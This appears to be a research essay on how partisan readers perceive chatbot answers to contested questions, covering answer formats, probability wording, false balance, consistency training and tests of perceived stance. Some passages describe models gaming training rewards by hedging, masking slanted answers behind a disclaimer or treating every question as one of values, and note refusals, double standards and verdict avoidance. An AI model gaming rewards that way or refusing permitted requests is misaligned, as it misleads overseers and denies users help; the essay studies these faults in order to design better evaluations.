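> **You raise an important point. Many emergencies may call for something other than an armed officer,** but *people in danger need help to arrive quickly.* **Change could bring real benefits,** although *it may also carry risks.* ***A careful approach that puts the community first is probably best.***

The two-case answer reports both sides and stops:

> **Supporters say that crisis workers handle mental health calls better than police officers do, and leave officers free to deal with serious crime.** *Opponents say that a smaller police budget would slow the response to violent crime, and that the poorest neighbourhoods would suffer first.*

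The declared answer adds an explicit statement that it endorses neither:

> Supporters say that crisis workers handle mental health calls better than police officers do, and free officers to deal with serious crime. Opponents say that a smaller police budget would slow the response to violent crime, and that the poorest neighbourhoods would suffer first. I am not taking a side. The choice depends on how you weigh better care in a crisis against the risk of slower help elsewhere, and evidence can't settle that. I haven't argued against your view, but that doesn't mean I share it.

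The split answer judges the facts and leaves the values open:

> **The evidence supports part of what you say. Cities that set up crisis teams made about a third fewer arrests on mental health calls, and the teams very likely (over 90%) caused most of that fall.** *None of those cities cut its police budget to pay for the teams, so nobody knows how a cut would affect violent crime.* Whether to pay for them by cutting the police, raising taxes or spending less on something else depends on priorities, and I am not taking a side.

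Either reader could quote most of the vague answer, and the chatbot states every claim in it as its own. Neither the supporter nor the opponent could tell from the answer that they had misread it. The answer may also be slanted. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques that can bias a text while it still appears objective. One is to follow a point with "but" or "although", which weakens whatever came before, and the vague answer does this twice to the supporter's case.

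Attributing each argument to its side makes an answer that presents both cases harder to misread, because a reader who quotes "supporters say" is quoting the supporters and not the chatbot. But nothing in the answer corrects a reader who thinks the order of the arguments reveals a preference.

The declared answer contains the same quotable sentences, because removing them would mean removing the arguments. A writer should instead add a statement that contradicts both misreadings. The statement added here also gives a reason, so the reader can see that the chatbot has considered the question. Its last sentence is there because people often take a neutral reply as affirmation, as Cheng and colleagues reported.

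The supporter may read the split answer's verdict on arrests as an endorsement of her whole proposal, so the answer has to make clear that the verdict covers only arrests.

Nobody appears to have compared these four formats with readers on both sides. A single statement may not be enough, since 42% of the people whose chatbot opened by disagreeing with them later said it had mostly agreed. Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests two untested precautions. The statement could go at the end, where readers expect the conclusion, and the answer could leave out compliments that only the person asking receives, such as "you raise an important point". The balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement, which implies neutrality without stating it.

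### Numbers beside probability words

The split answer puts "over 90%" next to "very likely" because people disagree widely about what such words mean. The best evidence comes from research on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and gives each probability word in its reports a fixed range. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from or based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors meant. One group had no guidance, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a range of percentages beside each word.

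| Phrase | IPCC's definition | Typical (median) reading, words only | Typical reading, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Putting numbers in the text reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. Many misreadings remained, but a table of definitions one click away helped less. Readers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges themselves. Budescu (2016) later recommended formats such as "Likely (65%-75%)" where the evidence allows it.

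When people misread phrases like "very likely", they mostly erred towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. If people read chatbots the same way, a firm verdict expressed only in words will seem closer to neutral than it was meant to be.

This error does not look much like projection. Budescu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between people's attitudes to climate change and their readings, although those who were more concerned tended to give "very likely" a higher number. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a later study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words. Even with numbers, only about 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions.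 But Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of SciDev.Net that some people may have let their own beliefs influence their estimates, which would be a form of projection.

These studies measured how strong a claim seemed to readers, which is one part of perceived stance. They fit with Wu and colleagues' finding that hedges barely changed which side people thought an AI had taken, because a hedge can make a verdict's strength unclear without hiding its direction. No one has tested whether numbers would help in chatbot answers to contested questions. They could help only with the factual part of an answer, since "70% likely that the city should cut the police budget" would give a value judgment a precision it can't have.

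### When most of the evidence is on one side

Giving each side a paragraph is reasonable when people disagree about priorities. It misleads when experts largely agree on a fact, because readers may think the experts are divided. Journalists call this false balance, and a common remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where most experts stand.

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether the remedy works. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. The economists strongly agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules, and 2% rejected this. They were divided on the other two, including whether a higher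 minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants saw only the percentages. The rest also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

The pair of comments made the economists seem less united on the statements where they strongly agreed, but made little difference on the others. People who read the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on the first group of statements to guide government policy. Both effects appeared even though these people could see the exact percentages and had read in the instructions that the comments came from opposite sides.

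Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews, with effects of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest effect was in the experiment where people had to rate each comment and so could hardly skip it. Chatbot users may also pay more attention to two vivid arguments than to a sentence about expert opinion.

Weight-of-evidence reporting does some good, though Koehler calls it "an imperfect remedy" in the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*. Imundo (2021) reports three experiments in which contrarian views on climate change lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them. According to Northwestern University (2022), emphasising the consensus then reduced the weight people gave to those who deny climate change.

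These experiments mainly measured what people believed about experts, not perceived stance, perceived slant or approval. Koehler also avoided subjects his participants were likely to have strong opinions about, so his results may not apply to partisans, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Still, the results give a writer a reason to state the verdict on a settled fact first, follow it with the share of experts who accept it, and mention the dissent in a clause instead of a separate paragraph. Koehler also suggests testing the effect of presenting comments in proportion to the number of experts behind them, which a chatbot could easily do by quoting, for example, nine economists who agree and one who doesn't.

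Answering a question about the carbon tax with "some say yes, others say no" would be verdict avoidance. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how senior experts developed rules to separate this fault from proper neutrality. Their procedure sorts a question by type, then applies a standard for that type. Answers to questions about values should be balanced and not steer the reader. If a question assumes something false, the answer should correct the assumption without overcorrecting. An answer may appeal to "nuance" only if the content is complex, not to disguise a one-sided response.

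It is unclear how often chatbots avoid verdicts they ought to give. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers in BMJ Open* reports that 49.6% of 250 health answers from five chatbots were problematic, including some that hedged and gave unscientific claims false balance. But that figure covers every kind of fault, and CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* notes that the researchers used adversarial questions. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that they did not shift to false balance when users expressed doubt about the science.

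### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Instructions may not be enough to make a model follow these rules. Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for its website. The model treated opposing subjects more alike but became less helpful by about the same amount. They therefore developed Political Consistency Training, which rewards a model for being both even-handed and helpful.

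The method targets differences that a reader can't see in a single answer. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a critique of Christianity, it wrote a strong one. It declined a similar request about Islam and offered to discuss particular doctrines or movements instead. Either response might seem defensible alone, but together they show a double standard.

Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model gets the same request about both subjects in a pair, for instance to argue that each is wrong, and two AI judges score the answers. One judge scores sentiment consistency by reading both answers together and looking for differences in tone, framing and emphasis. The other scores helpfulness consistency by reading the answers separately and marking whether each did what the user asked. A model can do well on sentiment consistency alone by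 hedging about everything, or on helpfulness consistency alone by arguing whatever it is told to.

For training, the researchers used about 1,000 other prompts. Half asked the model to say how good or bad something was, and the model earned more for helpful answers than for hedged ones. The other half were open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For these, an AI judge compared the answer with one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample, and placed it on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). The same judge also scored its helpfulness from 0 to 2. The reward r for an answer y to a prompt x was:

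r(y | x) = r_help(h), if x asks how good or bad something is

r(y | x) = r_bias(b) × r_aux(a), if x is an open request

Here h is the helpfulness score for the first kind of prompt, b is the position between the two samples, and a is the helpfulness score for an open request. r_bias is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a slightly slanted one and 1 for a strongly slanted one. r_aux is 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for a fence-sitting one and 0 for a broken one. The last column below shows what would happen if the two terms were added.

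| Answer to an open request | r_bias | r_aux | Reward (multiplied) | If added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Adding the scores would give a hedging answer 5 of 7 points and a broken answer 4. Multiplying them cuts the reward for hedging to a third of the maximum and the reward for a broken answer to zero. Hedging still earns slightly more than a strong slant, so a model that can't do better than either would have some incentive to hedge on open requests. The other half of the training discourages this, because r_help falls to −4 for the least helpful answers.

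Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%.

All of these scores come from AI judges, and Phan and colleagues report no test with human readers. To reduce the risk of favoring their own model, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge answers during training and GPT-5.5 to judge them afterwards. When they tried three other judges, the trained model always had the highest average, but its sentiment consistency fell as low as 45.2%. Gemini also wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning samples, and if one was more extreme than the other, the model would have learned a skewed standard of balance.

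The scores rate the text, not perceived stance, perceived slant, approval or attitude change. Treating both sides alike doesn't make the model's position clear, because people who ask for one side's case may take the answer as endorsement. The model could add one sentence, such as "This is the case you asked for, and I am not endorsing it." The helpfulness judge's instructions allow a single brief caveat, so this should lower the helpfulness score little or not at all.

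### Training on feedback that is known to be biased

Political Consistency Training depends on a judge with a sound idea of balance. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead tried to get good behaviour from flawed feedback by telling the model during training what kind of feedback it was getting.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, on political texts that each had a progressive or conservative slant. Each prompt included a label describing the slant of the text that followed. They then gave the model a label it had not seen in training, "UNBIASED". The idea is that a model that has learned what the labels mean can work out what the new one requires.

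The model trained with labels treated the two sides even-handedly in 64.8% of 1,350 new pairs of requests, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without labels and 49.4% for one trained with the labels in random order, so the meaning of the labels mattered. The original model, which received the unbiased instruction but was not trained on the slanted texts, scored 82.0%. The labels therefore reversed about half of the drop caused by the biased training. Another AI model did the scoring, and Harris and colleagues describe their experiments as a small proof of concept.

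The method might suit ratings from partisans. A developer could label each rating with the rater's side, so that the model learns which answers please supporters and which please opponents, and then ask the model for an answer that would satisfy a careful reader on either side. This use is speculative, and it might also make the model better at telling each side what it wants to hear.

### Rewarding answers that people read correctly

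None of these methods rewards a model for being understood. A developer could do so directly with a perceived-stance reward:

1. A person decides in advance what position the answer should take, for example "crisis teams reduce arrests, and no side on the budget".
2. The model writes an answer.
3. Supporters and opponents of the policy read the same answer and say what position it took, with "no side" as one of the options.
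4. The model earns a reward that depends on how many of them are right.

A simple reward is R = q × min(c_S, c_O), where c_S and c_O are the shares of supporters and opponents who name the intended position, and q is a usefulness score from 0 to 1. The formula takes the lower share so that a model can't make up for confusing one side by being very clear to the other. All the numbers below are invented.

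| Answer to the police question | c_S | c_O | q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Two cases | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Declared | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| "I take no position" and nothing else | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

People can't read every answer that a model writes in training, so an AI would have to read most of them instead. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) uses an AI judge that could be adapted for this. The judge decides whether a model agreed with a claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage, and must cite the words that support its decision. However, AI judges may be bad at recognising neutrality. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that AI fact-checkers under-use verdicts such as "conflicting", even when their instructions spell out when to choose them. A model trained to satisfy a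 judge with this weakness would learn to state its neutrality more and more explicitly.

A blunt disclaimer could let a slanted answer earn the reward, even with human readers. If an answer opened with "I TAKE NO SIDE", spent three paragraphs on the case for crisis teams and gave the opponents one weak sentence, most readers might accurately report that it claimed no position, and the model would earn nearly the full reward. An AI judge may not catch this either. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), some answers supplied the arguments a user had asked for but attributed them to distortion or stereotype, or rebutted each one. A judge from OpenAI treated these answers as proper compliance because they contained substantive text, while one from Google did not.

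A developer could remove the disclaimer, ask people on both sides which way the rest of the answer leans, and multiply the reward by a balance score, much as Phan and colleagues do. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gives AI judges a useful category for answers that openly mention a conflict between two sources but still lean towards one. The balance score should apply only to questions of value, because an answer about a settled fact should lean towards the side that has the fact right.

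A model could also exploit the training by treating every question as a matter of values, because it is easy to make clear that an answer takes no side. A person should therefore decide the intended position before the model writes anything.

### What a stated position might cost

People may trust a chatbot less once it takes a position. This is a risk when it gives a verdict on a fact that one side disputes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less satisfied with a chatbot that disagreed with them. The risk seems smaller when the stated position is "no side". Harrison reports that more users trust models when the models are told to be neutral, and balanced answers lost little approval on most issues in Stray and colleagues' data. Both results concern approval, and neither study isolated the effect of stating a position explicitly. People who had wrongly believed that the chatbot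 was on their side may well trust it less, but their earlier trust depended on a misunderstanding.

A more serious worry is that a popular chatbot could influence millions of people by giving them all the same verdict in private, whereas a newspaper columnist reaches some readers with one opinion among many. This is a good reason for chatbots not to take sides on questions of value, but, as Stray and colleagues argued, it can't justify withholding facts.

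Stating the chatbot's view plainly might at least help readers discount it, but the evidence is mixed. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings about bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. In Fisher and colleagues' experiments, however, people who noticed a chatbot's bias were influenced just as much as those who didn't.

"I am not taking a side" can also sound like a politician avoiding the question. Giving the reason for not taking one should help, and so should offering something useful, as ChatGPT did when it offered to compare candidates for the West Virginia voter. "I am not taking a side" is accurate whichever way a model leans, because it describes only what the answer does. "I have no view" would be hard to defend for GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly always named the Democrat when Convovo forced it to choose.

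## How to test whether readers get the position right

A developer has to measure what position readers think an answer takes before it can reward answers that people read correctly. Companies and researchers already test chatbots for political neutrality, but they mostly score the text or ask readers whether it represents them. An answer could pass all of these tests even if the supporter and the opponent of the police proposal each believed it took their side.

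### What existing tests score

Anthropic tests Claude with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in a pair come from opposite political sides, as if the supporter asked for an essay in favour of moving police funds and the opponent asked for one against it. A Claude model then grades whether both prompts got answers of similar depth and quality (even-handedness), whether the answers acknowledge opposing perspectives, and whether Claude refused to engage.

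In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. A model can improve on one property but not another. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6, although their even-handedness scores differed by only about a percentage point.

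If Claude wrote equally good essays for the supporter's side and the opponent's, it would get full marks for even-handedness, even if both readers thought Claude agreed with them.

The scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree, while Claude failed such pairs for lack of substance. *Clash of Languages* applied a similar procedure to 11 models in 16 languages. Three AI judges graded the same pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the judge. That 11.3-point gap is more than three times the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

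OpenAI grades answers one at a time. It defines political bias as five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

In October 2025, OpenAI reported results from a test in which a GPT-5 model scored answers to about 500 questions for bias, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. The scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI said that its GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers OpenAI had written to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models.

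The rule against amplifying the user's stance should detect a chatbot that actually sides with whoever is asking. But an answer that attributes one argument to supporters and another to opponents has none of the five faults, and a reader on either side could still think it favoured their position.

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) use expert rules instead. The rules come from their organisation, Forum AI, and vary with the type of question, as do those in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. An essay for one side can therefore pass if the user requested it but fail if the user asked an open question. Experts who applied the rules independently agreed fairly well (0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and an AI judge's verdicts were close to theirs. The judge then graded four models' answers to 3,135 questions.

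| Model, May 2026 | Answers that passed as neutral | Failures with a clear lean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | Left 4.9 times as often as right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | Left 12.7 times as often as right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | Left 15.5 times as often as right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | Right 4.2 times as often as left |

A pass means that an answer follows rules its readers have never seen. The rules may well be good, but a partisan reader can still get the answer's position wrong.

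The OvertonScore does use ordinary readers. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable in public debate. According to Stray and colleagues, Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed the score in a study with 1,208 participants. Their participants rated from 1 to 5 how well an answer represented their view, and the researchers grouped them by opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adapts the method and gives a formula for the share of groups an answer covers:

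C = (1/K) × Σ 1{r̄ₖ ≥ τ}

Here K is the number of groups, r̄ₖ is the average rating from group k, and τ is the rating an answer needs to count as covering a group. Each group counts equally, whatever its size. For example, if four groups have 5, 4, 2 and 2 members and an answer covers only the two largest, it scores 2/4, or 0.5, although those groups contain 9 of the 13 people.

Adding more views can only raise an answer's OvertonScore, so a model could score well by writing long answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also checking that people hold the views an answer includes. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that the OvertonScore has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality, so a high score should not be taken as evidence that an answer seems neutral.

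Projection could even raise an OvertonScore. Supporters and opponents who wrongly believe that an answer agrees with them will probably say that it represents their view well. An answer made up of platitudes could therefore get a perfect score, just as it could get maximum equal approval.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), an AI judge decides whether a response answers a question with "yes", "no", "both" or "other". A direct test would ask people on each side a similar question.

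### A direct test of perceived stance

For the police question, the test could go as follows:

1. **Fix the intended position.** Before recruiting anyone, the researchers write down what the answer is meant to say, for example "takes no side on moving police funds". A supporter and an opponent who are not taking part check that the text fits this description.
2. **Recruit both sides.** Supporters and opponents give their own position a few days before they read anything, along with their positions on several unrelated issues.
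3. **Show one answer.** Each person reads a single answer. Half of each side see the supporters' argument first, and the rest see the opponents' argument first.
4. **Ask for a restatement.** Readers explain in a sentence or two what the answer said about the proposal, before they see any response options.
5. **Ask about the stance.** "What position did the answer take on moving police funds to social services?" The options are "supports it", "opposes it", "takes no side" and "not sure".
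6. **Ask about approval on a separate page.** Readers say whether the answer was good and fair.
7. **Repeat after a week.** The same people answer the stance question again without rereading the text.

Some readers on each side should get an answer that openly argues for the proposal or against it. These answers serve as controls because their position is hard to miss. If 15% of supporters say that an answer arguing against the proposal supports it, some of the errors on the balanced answer are probably careless too. The controls have to be blunt because readers can miss a subtler position. Feroz and Kunst cite research in which people correctly identified a model's intended partisan identity only 46% of the time.

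The stance question should mention the policy but not the reader. Asking whether the answer "agreed" would be ambiguous, as it may have been in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can compare the reported stance with the reader's own afterwards.

Offering "takes no side" lets people give the correct response, which the forced choices in earlier experiments prevented, but it also gives someone who skimmed the text a safe option. The openly one-sided controls help here, because a person who ticks "takes no side" after reading one has not read it properly. The researchers should report the results both with and without such people, because dropping everyone who misread a control might remove the readers who project most.

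The restatements show what people meant by the option they ticked. One supporter might write, "It said the city should fund crisis teams," which is a clear misreading. Another might write, "It said our side has a point," and tick "supports it" because no other option was closer. Coders should read the restatements without knowing which side the person was on or which option they ticked.

Asking readers again after a week tests whether they remember the AI's answer as more favourable to their side than it seemed at the time, as the death penalty experiment suggests they might. Since some people will not come back, the comparison should include only those who responded both times.

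Showing readers one answer at a time matters because comparing versions side by side may change how biased they seem. In Feroz and Kunst's study, 100 conservatives who compared original headlines with softened versions side by side rated the softened versions as slightly less biased (59.4 against 63.1 out of 100). In the main experiment, where each reader saw only one version of each headline, softening made no significant difference to perceived bias.

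The researchers should also use many questions and several answers to each, because a result from one answer about police budgets could easily come from the wording of a single sentence. In *Clash of Languages*, the wording of a request had more effect on where a "neutral" passage fell between the two sides than the model, topic or language did. The researchers could also show the same answers to people with no opinion on the issue, to check for an unintended lean.

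When an answer takes a position on a fact but not on the policy, the test needs a separate stance question for each. For example, researchers could ask, "Did the answer say that crisis teams reduce arrests?" and "Did it say that the city should cut the police budget to pay for them?" The correct responses are yes and no, but a supporter of the cut may answer yes to both.

### Measuring agreement reported by every side

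Let a_S be the share of supporters who say that the answer supports the proposal, and a_O the share of opponents who say that it opposes the proposal. These are the people on each side who think it agrees with them. The rate of agreement reported by every side is the smaller share:

A = min(a_S, a_O)

Suppose 200 supporters and 200 opponents read the same balanced answer, and 45% of supporters and 40% of opponents say it agreed with them. Then A, the lower of the two percentages, is 40%, so at least 40% of the readers on each side saw agreement in an answer that expressed none.

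Averaging the two shares would be misleading. If 80% of supporters and 5% of opponents said the answer agreed with them, the average would be 42.5%, but the most likely explanation would be that the answer favoured the proposal. A is the smaller share, only 5%, so it correctly shows little sign that both sides felt backed.

The equivalent measure for hostile readings, H, is the smaller of two shares: the share of readers on each side who say the answer took the other side. The table shows the results that different kinds of reading would produce. All the numbers are invented, and readers not shown said "takes no side" or "not sure".

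| What happened | Supporters: with them / against them | Opponents: with them / against them | A | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many on both sides projected | 45% / 10% | 40% / 12% | 40% | 10% |
| Many on both sides read it as hostile | 9% / 44% | 11% / 41% | 9% | 41% |
| The answer really favoured the proposal | 62% / 4% | 5% / 58% | 5% | 4% |
| Most people read it correctly | 7% / 6% | 6% / 8% | 6% | 6% |
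| Everyone clicked at random | 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last row is a reason to report both measures. People who click at random choose "supports it" and "opposes it" equally often, so they add equally to the agreeing and hostile shares. In the first row, 12% of opponents said the answer was against them, so random clicking can explain at most about 12 of the 40 points of agreement among opponents.

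If half of the people on one side read the balanced answer as agreeing with them and the other half read it as hostile, A and H would both be high, much as they would be if people clicked at random. The one-sided control answers would distinguish these cases, because people who click at random also get those wrong.

If 40% of opponents in a study with 200 readers on each side read the answer as agreeing with them, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 7 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 33% and 47%. Halving the margin would take 800 readers on each side.

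A is also slightly too low on average when the two sides are similar, because it uses whichever group happened to come out lower. If the true share were 40% on both sides, samples of 200 would give an average A of about 38%. This matters little for a result of 40%, but it could make a small problem look even smaller.

Comparing two versions of an answer takes more people than testing one. Suppose adding "I am not taking a side" reduced the share of opponents who read the answer as agreeing with them from 40% to 30%. With 200 opponents reading each version, the margin of error for the difference would be about 9 points, and the study would fail to detect a real improvement of that size more than 40% of the time.

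### People who know the right answer and give another

Some people may understand the answer and still report that it took a side. Political scientists use the term partisan cheerleading for survey responses that show support for a party or cause instead of stating what the person believes. An opponent of the police proposal might tick "supports it" to complain about technology companies, which could look like hostile reading. A supporter might tick the same option because she likes the idea of a well-informed machine on her side, which could look like projection.

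A common way to discourage cheerleading is to pay people for correct responses. This suits the test because the researchers fixed the intended position in advance, so the stance question has a correct response. They could offer a random half of the readers a dollar for getting it right. If the share of opponents who said the answer agreed with them fell from 40% without payment to 25% with it, the remaining 25% would more probably be sincerely mistaken.

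The 15-point drop would be harder to interpret because payment discourages cheerleading but also makes people read more carefully than they would at home. If payment also reduced errors on the one-sided control answers, better attention probably explains some of the drop, although people can cheerlead about those answers too. The unpaid figure may be closer to the truth about ordinary use if most of the errors come from haste, and the paid figure may be closer if most come from cheerleading.

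People who are paid for correct responses can also learn what the researchers want. Someone who reads five balanced answers in a row will soon learn that "takes no side" earns the payment. Researchers can avoid this by giving each person only one answer. If people have to read several, the researchers should include enough one-sided answers that no single response is right most of the time, and wait until the end to tell people their scores.

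These methods don't work for measuring approval. Readers can't be wrong about whether they liked an answer, so there is no correct response to pay them for.

### Can AI models stand in for readers?

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new answer is slow and expensive, so a developer might prefer to have a language model play the supporter and the opponent. Feroz and Kunst tested this kind of substitution in their experiments with softened MSNBC headlines. For each of 176 Republican participants, they gave OpenAI's o3-mini a profile with the same age, gender, race, trust in the media and strength of conservative identity. The simulated and real participants rated the same headlines, which o3-mini itself had softened by replacing words such as "attack" with "criticism".

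| Change in average rating after softening | Real readers | Simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives (0 to 6) | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Tells the whole story (1 to 7) | −0.01 | +0.25 |
| Open to considering the perspective (1 to 7) | +0.04 | +0.29 |

The changes were statistically significant on every measure among simulated readers, but on none among real readers. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, also produced significant effects on every measure. A developer who relied on simulated readers would have concluded that the softer wording worked.

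The models did better when the rewriting was more thorough. In the second experiment, which reframed the headlines, simulated readers generally shifted in the same direction as real ones, though some of the simulated shifts were significantly larger. Three of the six models also predicted that liberals would turn against the new versions, but real liberals did not.

The most relevant failure concerns political identity. All six models predicted, as a theory of partisanship might, that reframing would work better on people who identified strongly with their political group, but Feroz and Kunst found no such pattern among the real participants. Someone who used simulated partisans to study projection could likewise end up measuring what a model has learned about partisans instead of how partisans read.

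Feroz and Kunst also cite a broader comparison, a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions (effects that differ between groups or conditions). The models also tended to exaggerate the size of effects. If a sentence such as "I am not taking a side" helps supporters more than opponents, that is an interaction, so language models may be less reliable at predicting it.

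These experiments measured perceived slant and approval, and they used headlines from a liberal outlet. Nobody appears to have compared real and simulated readers on what position they think a balanced chatbot answer takes. Simulated readers might match real ones better on this question, since identifying a text's position depends less on feelings than trusting the text does. But a model that identifies the position correctly may be bad at predicting the answers of people who misread it. Anthropic gave a similar caution about its tests of influence campaigns, saying that success against simulated targets does not necessarily mean success with real people.

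Models can still make the test cheaper. A developer could have several models from different companies read each draft without role-playing a partisan. Rewriting the drafts they flag as taking a side would remove some accidental slants before real readers see the text. The developer could then test a sample of the remaining answers on supporters and opponents, and check how often the models' verdicts match theirs. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends such checks especially for perspectives that are unfamiliar to the AI judge.
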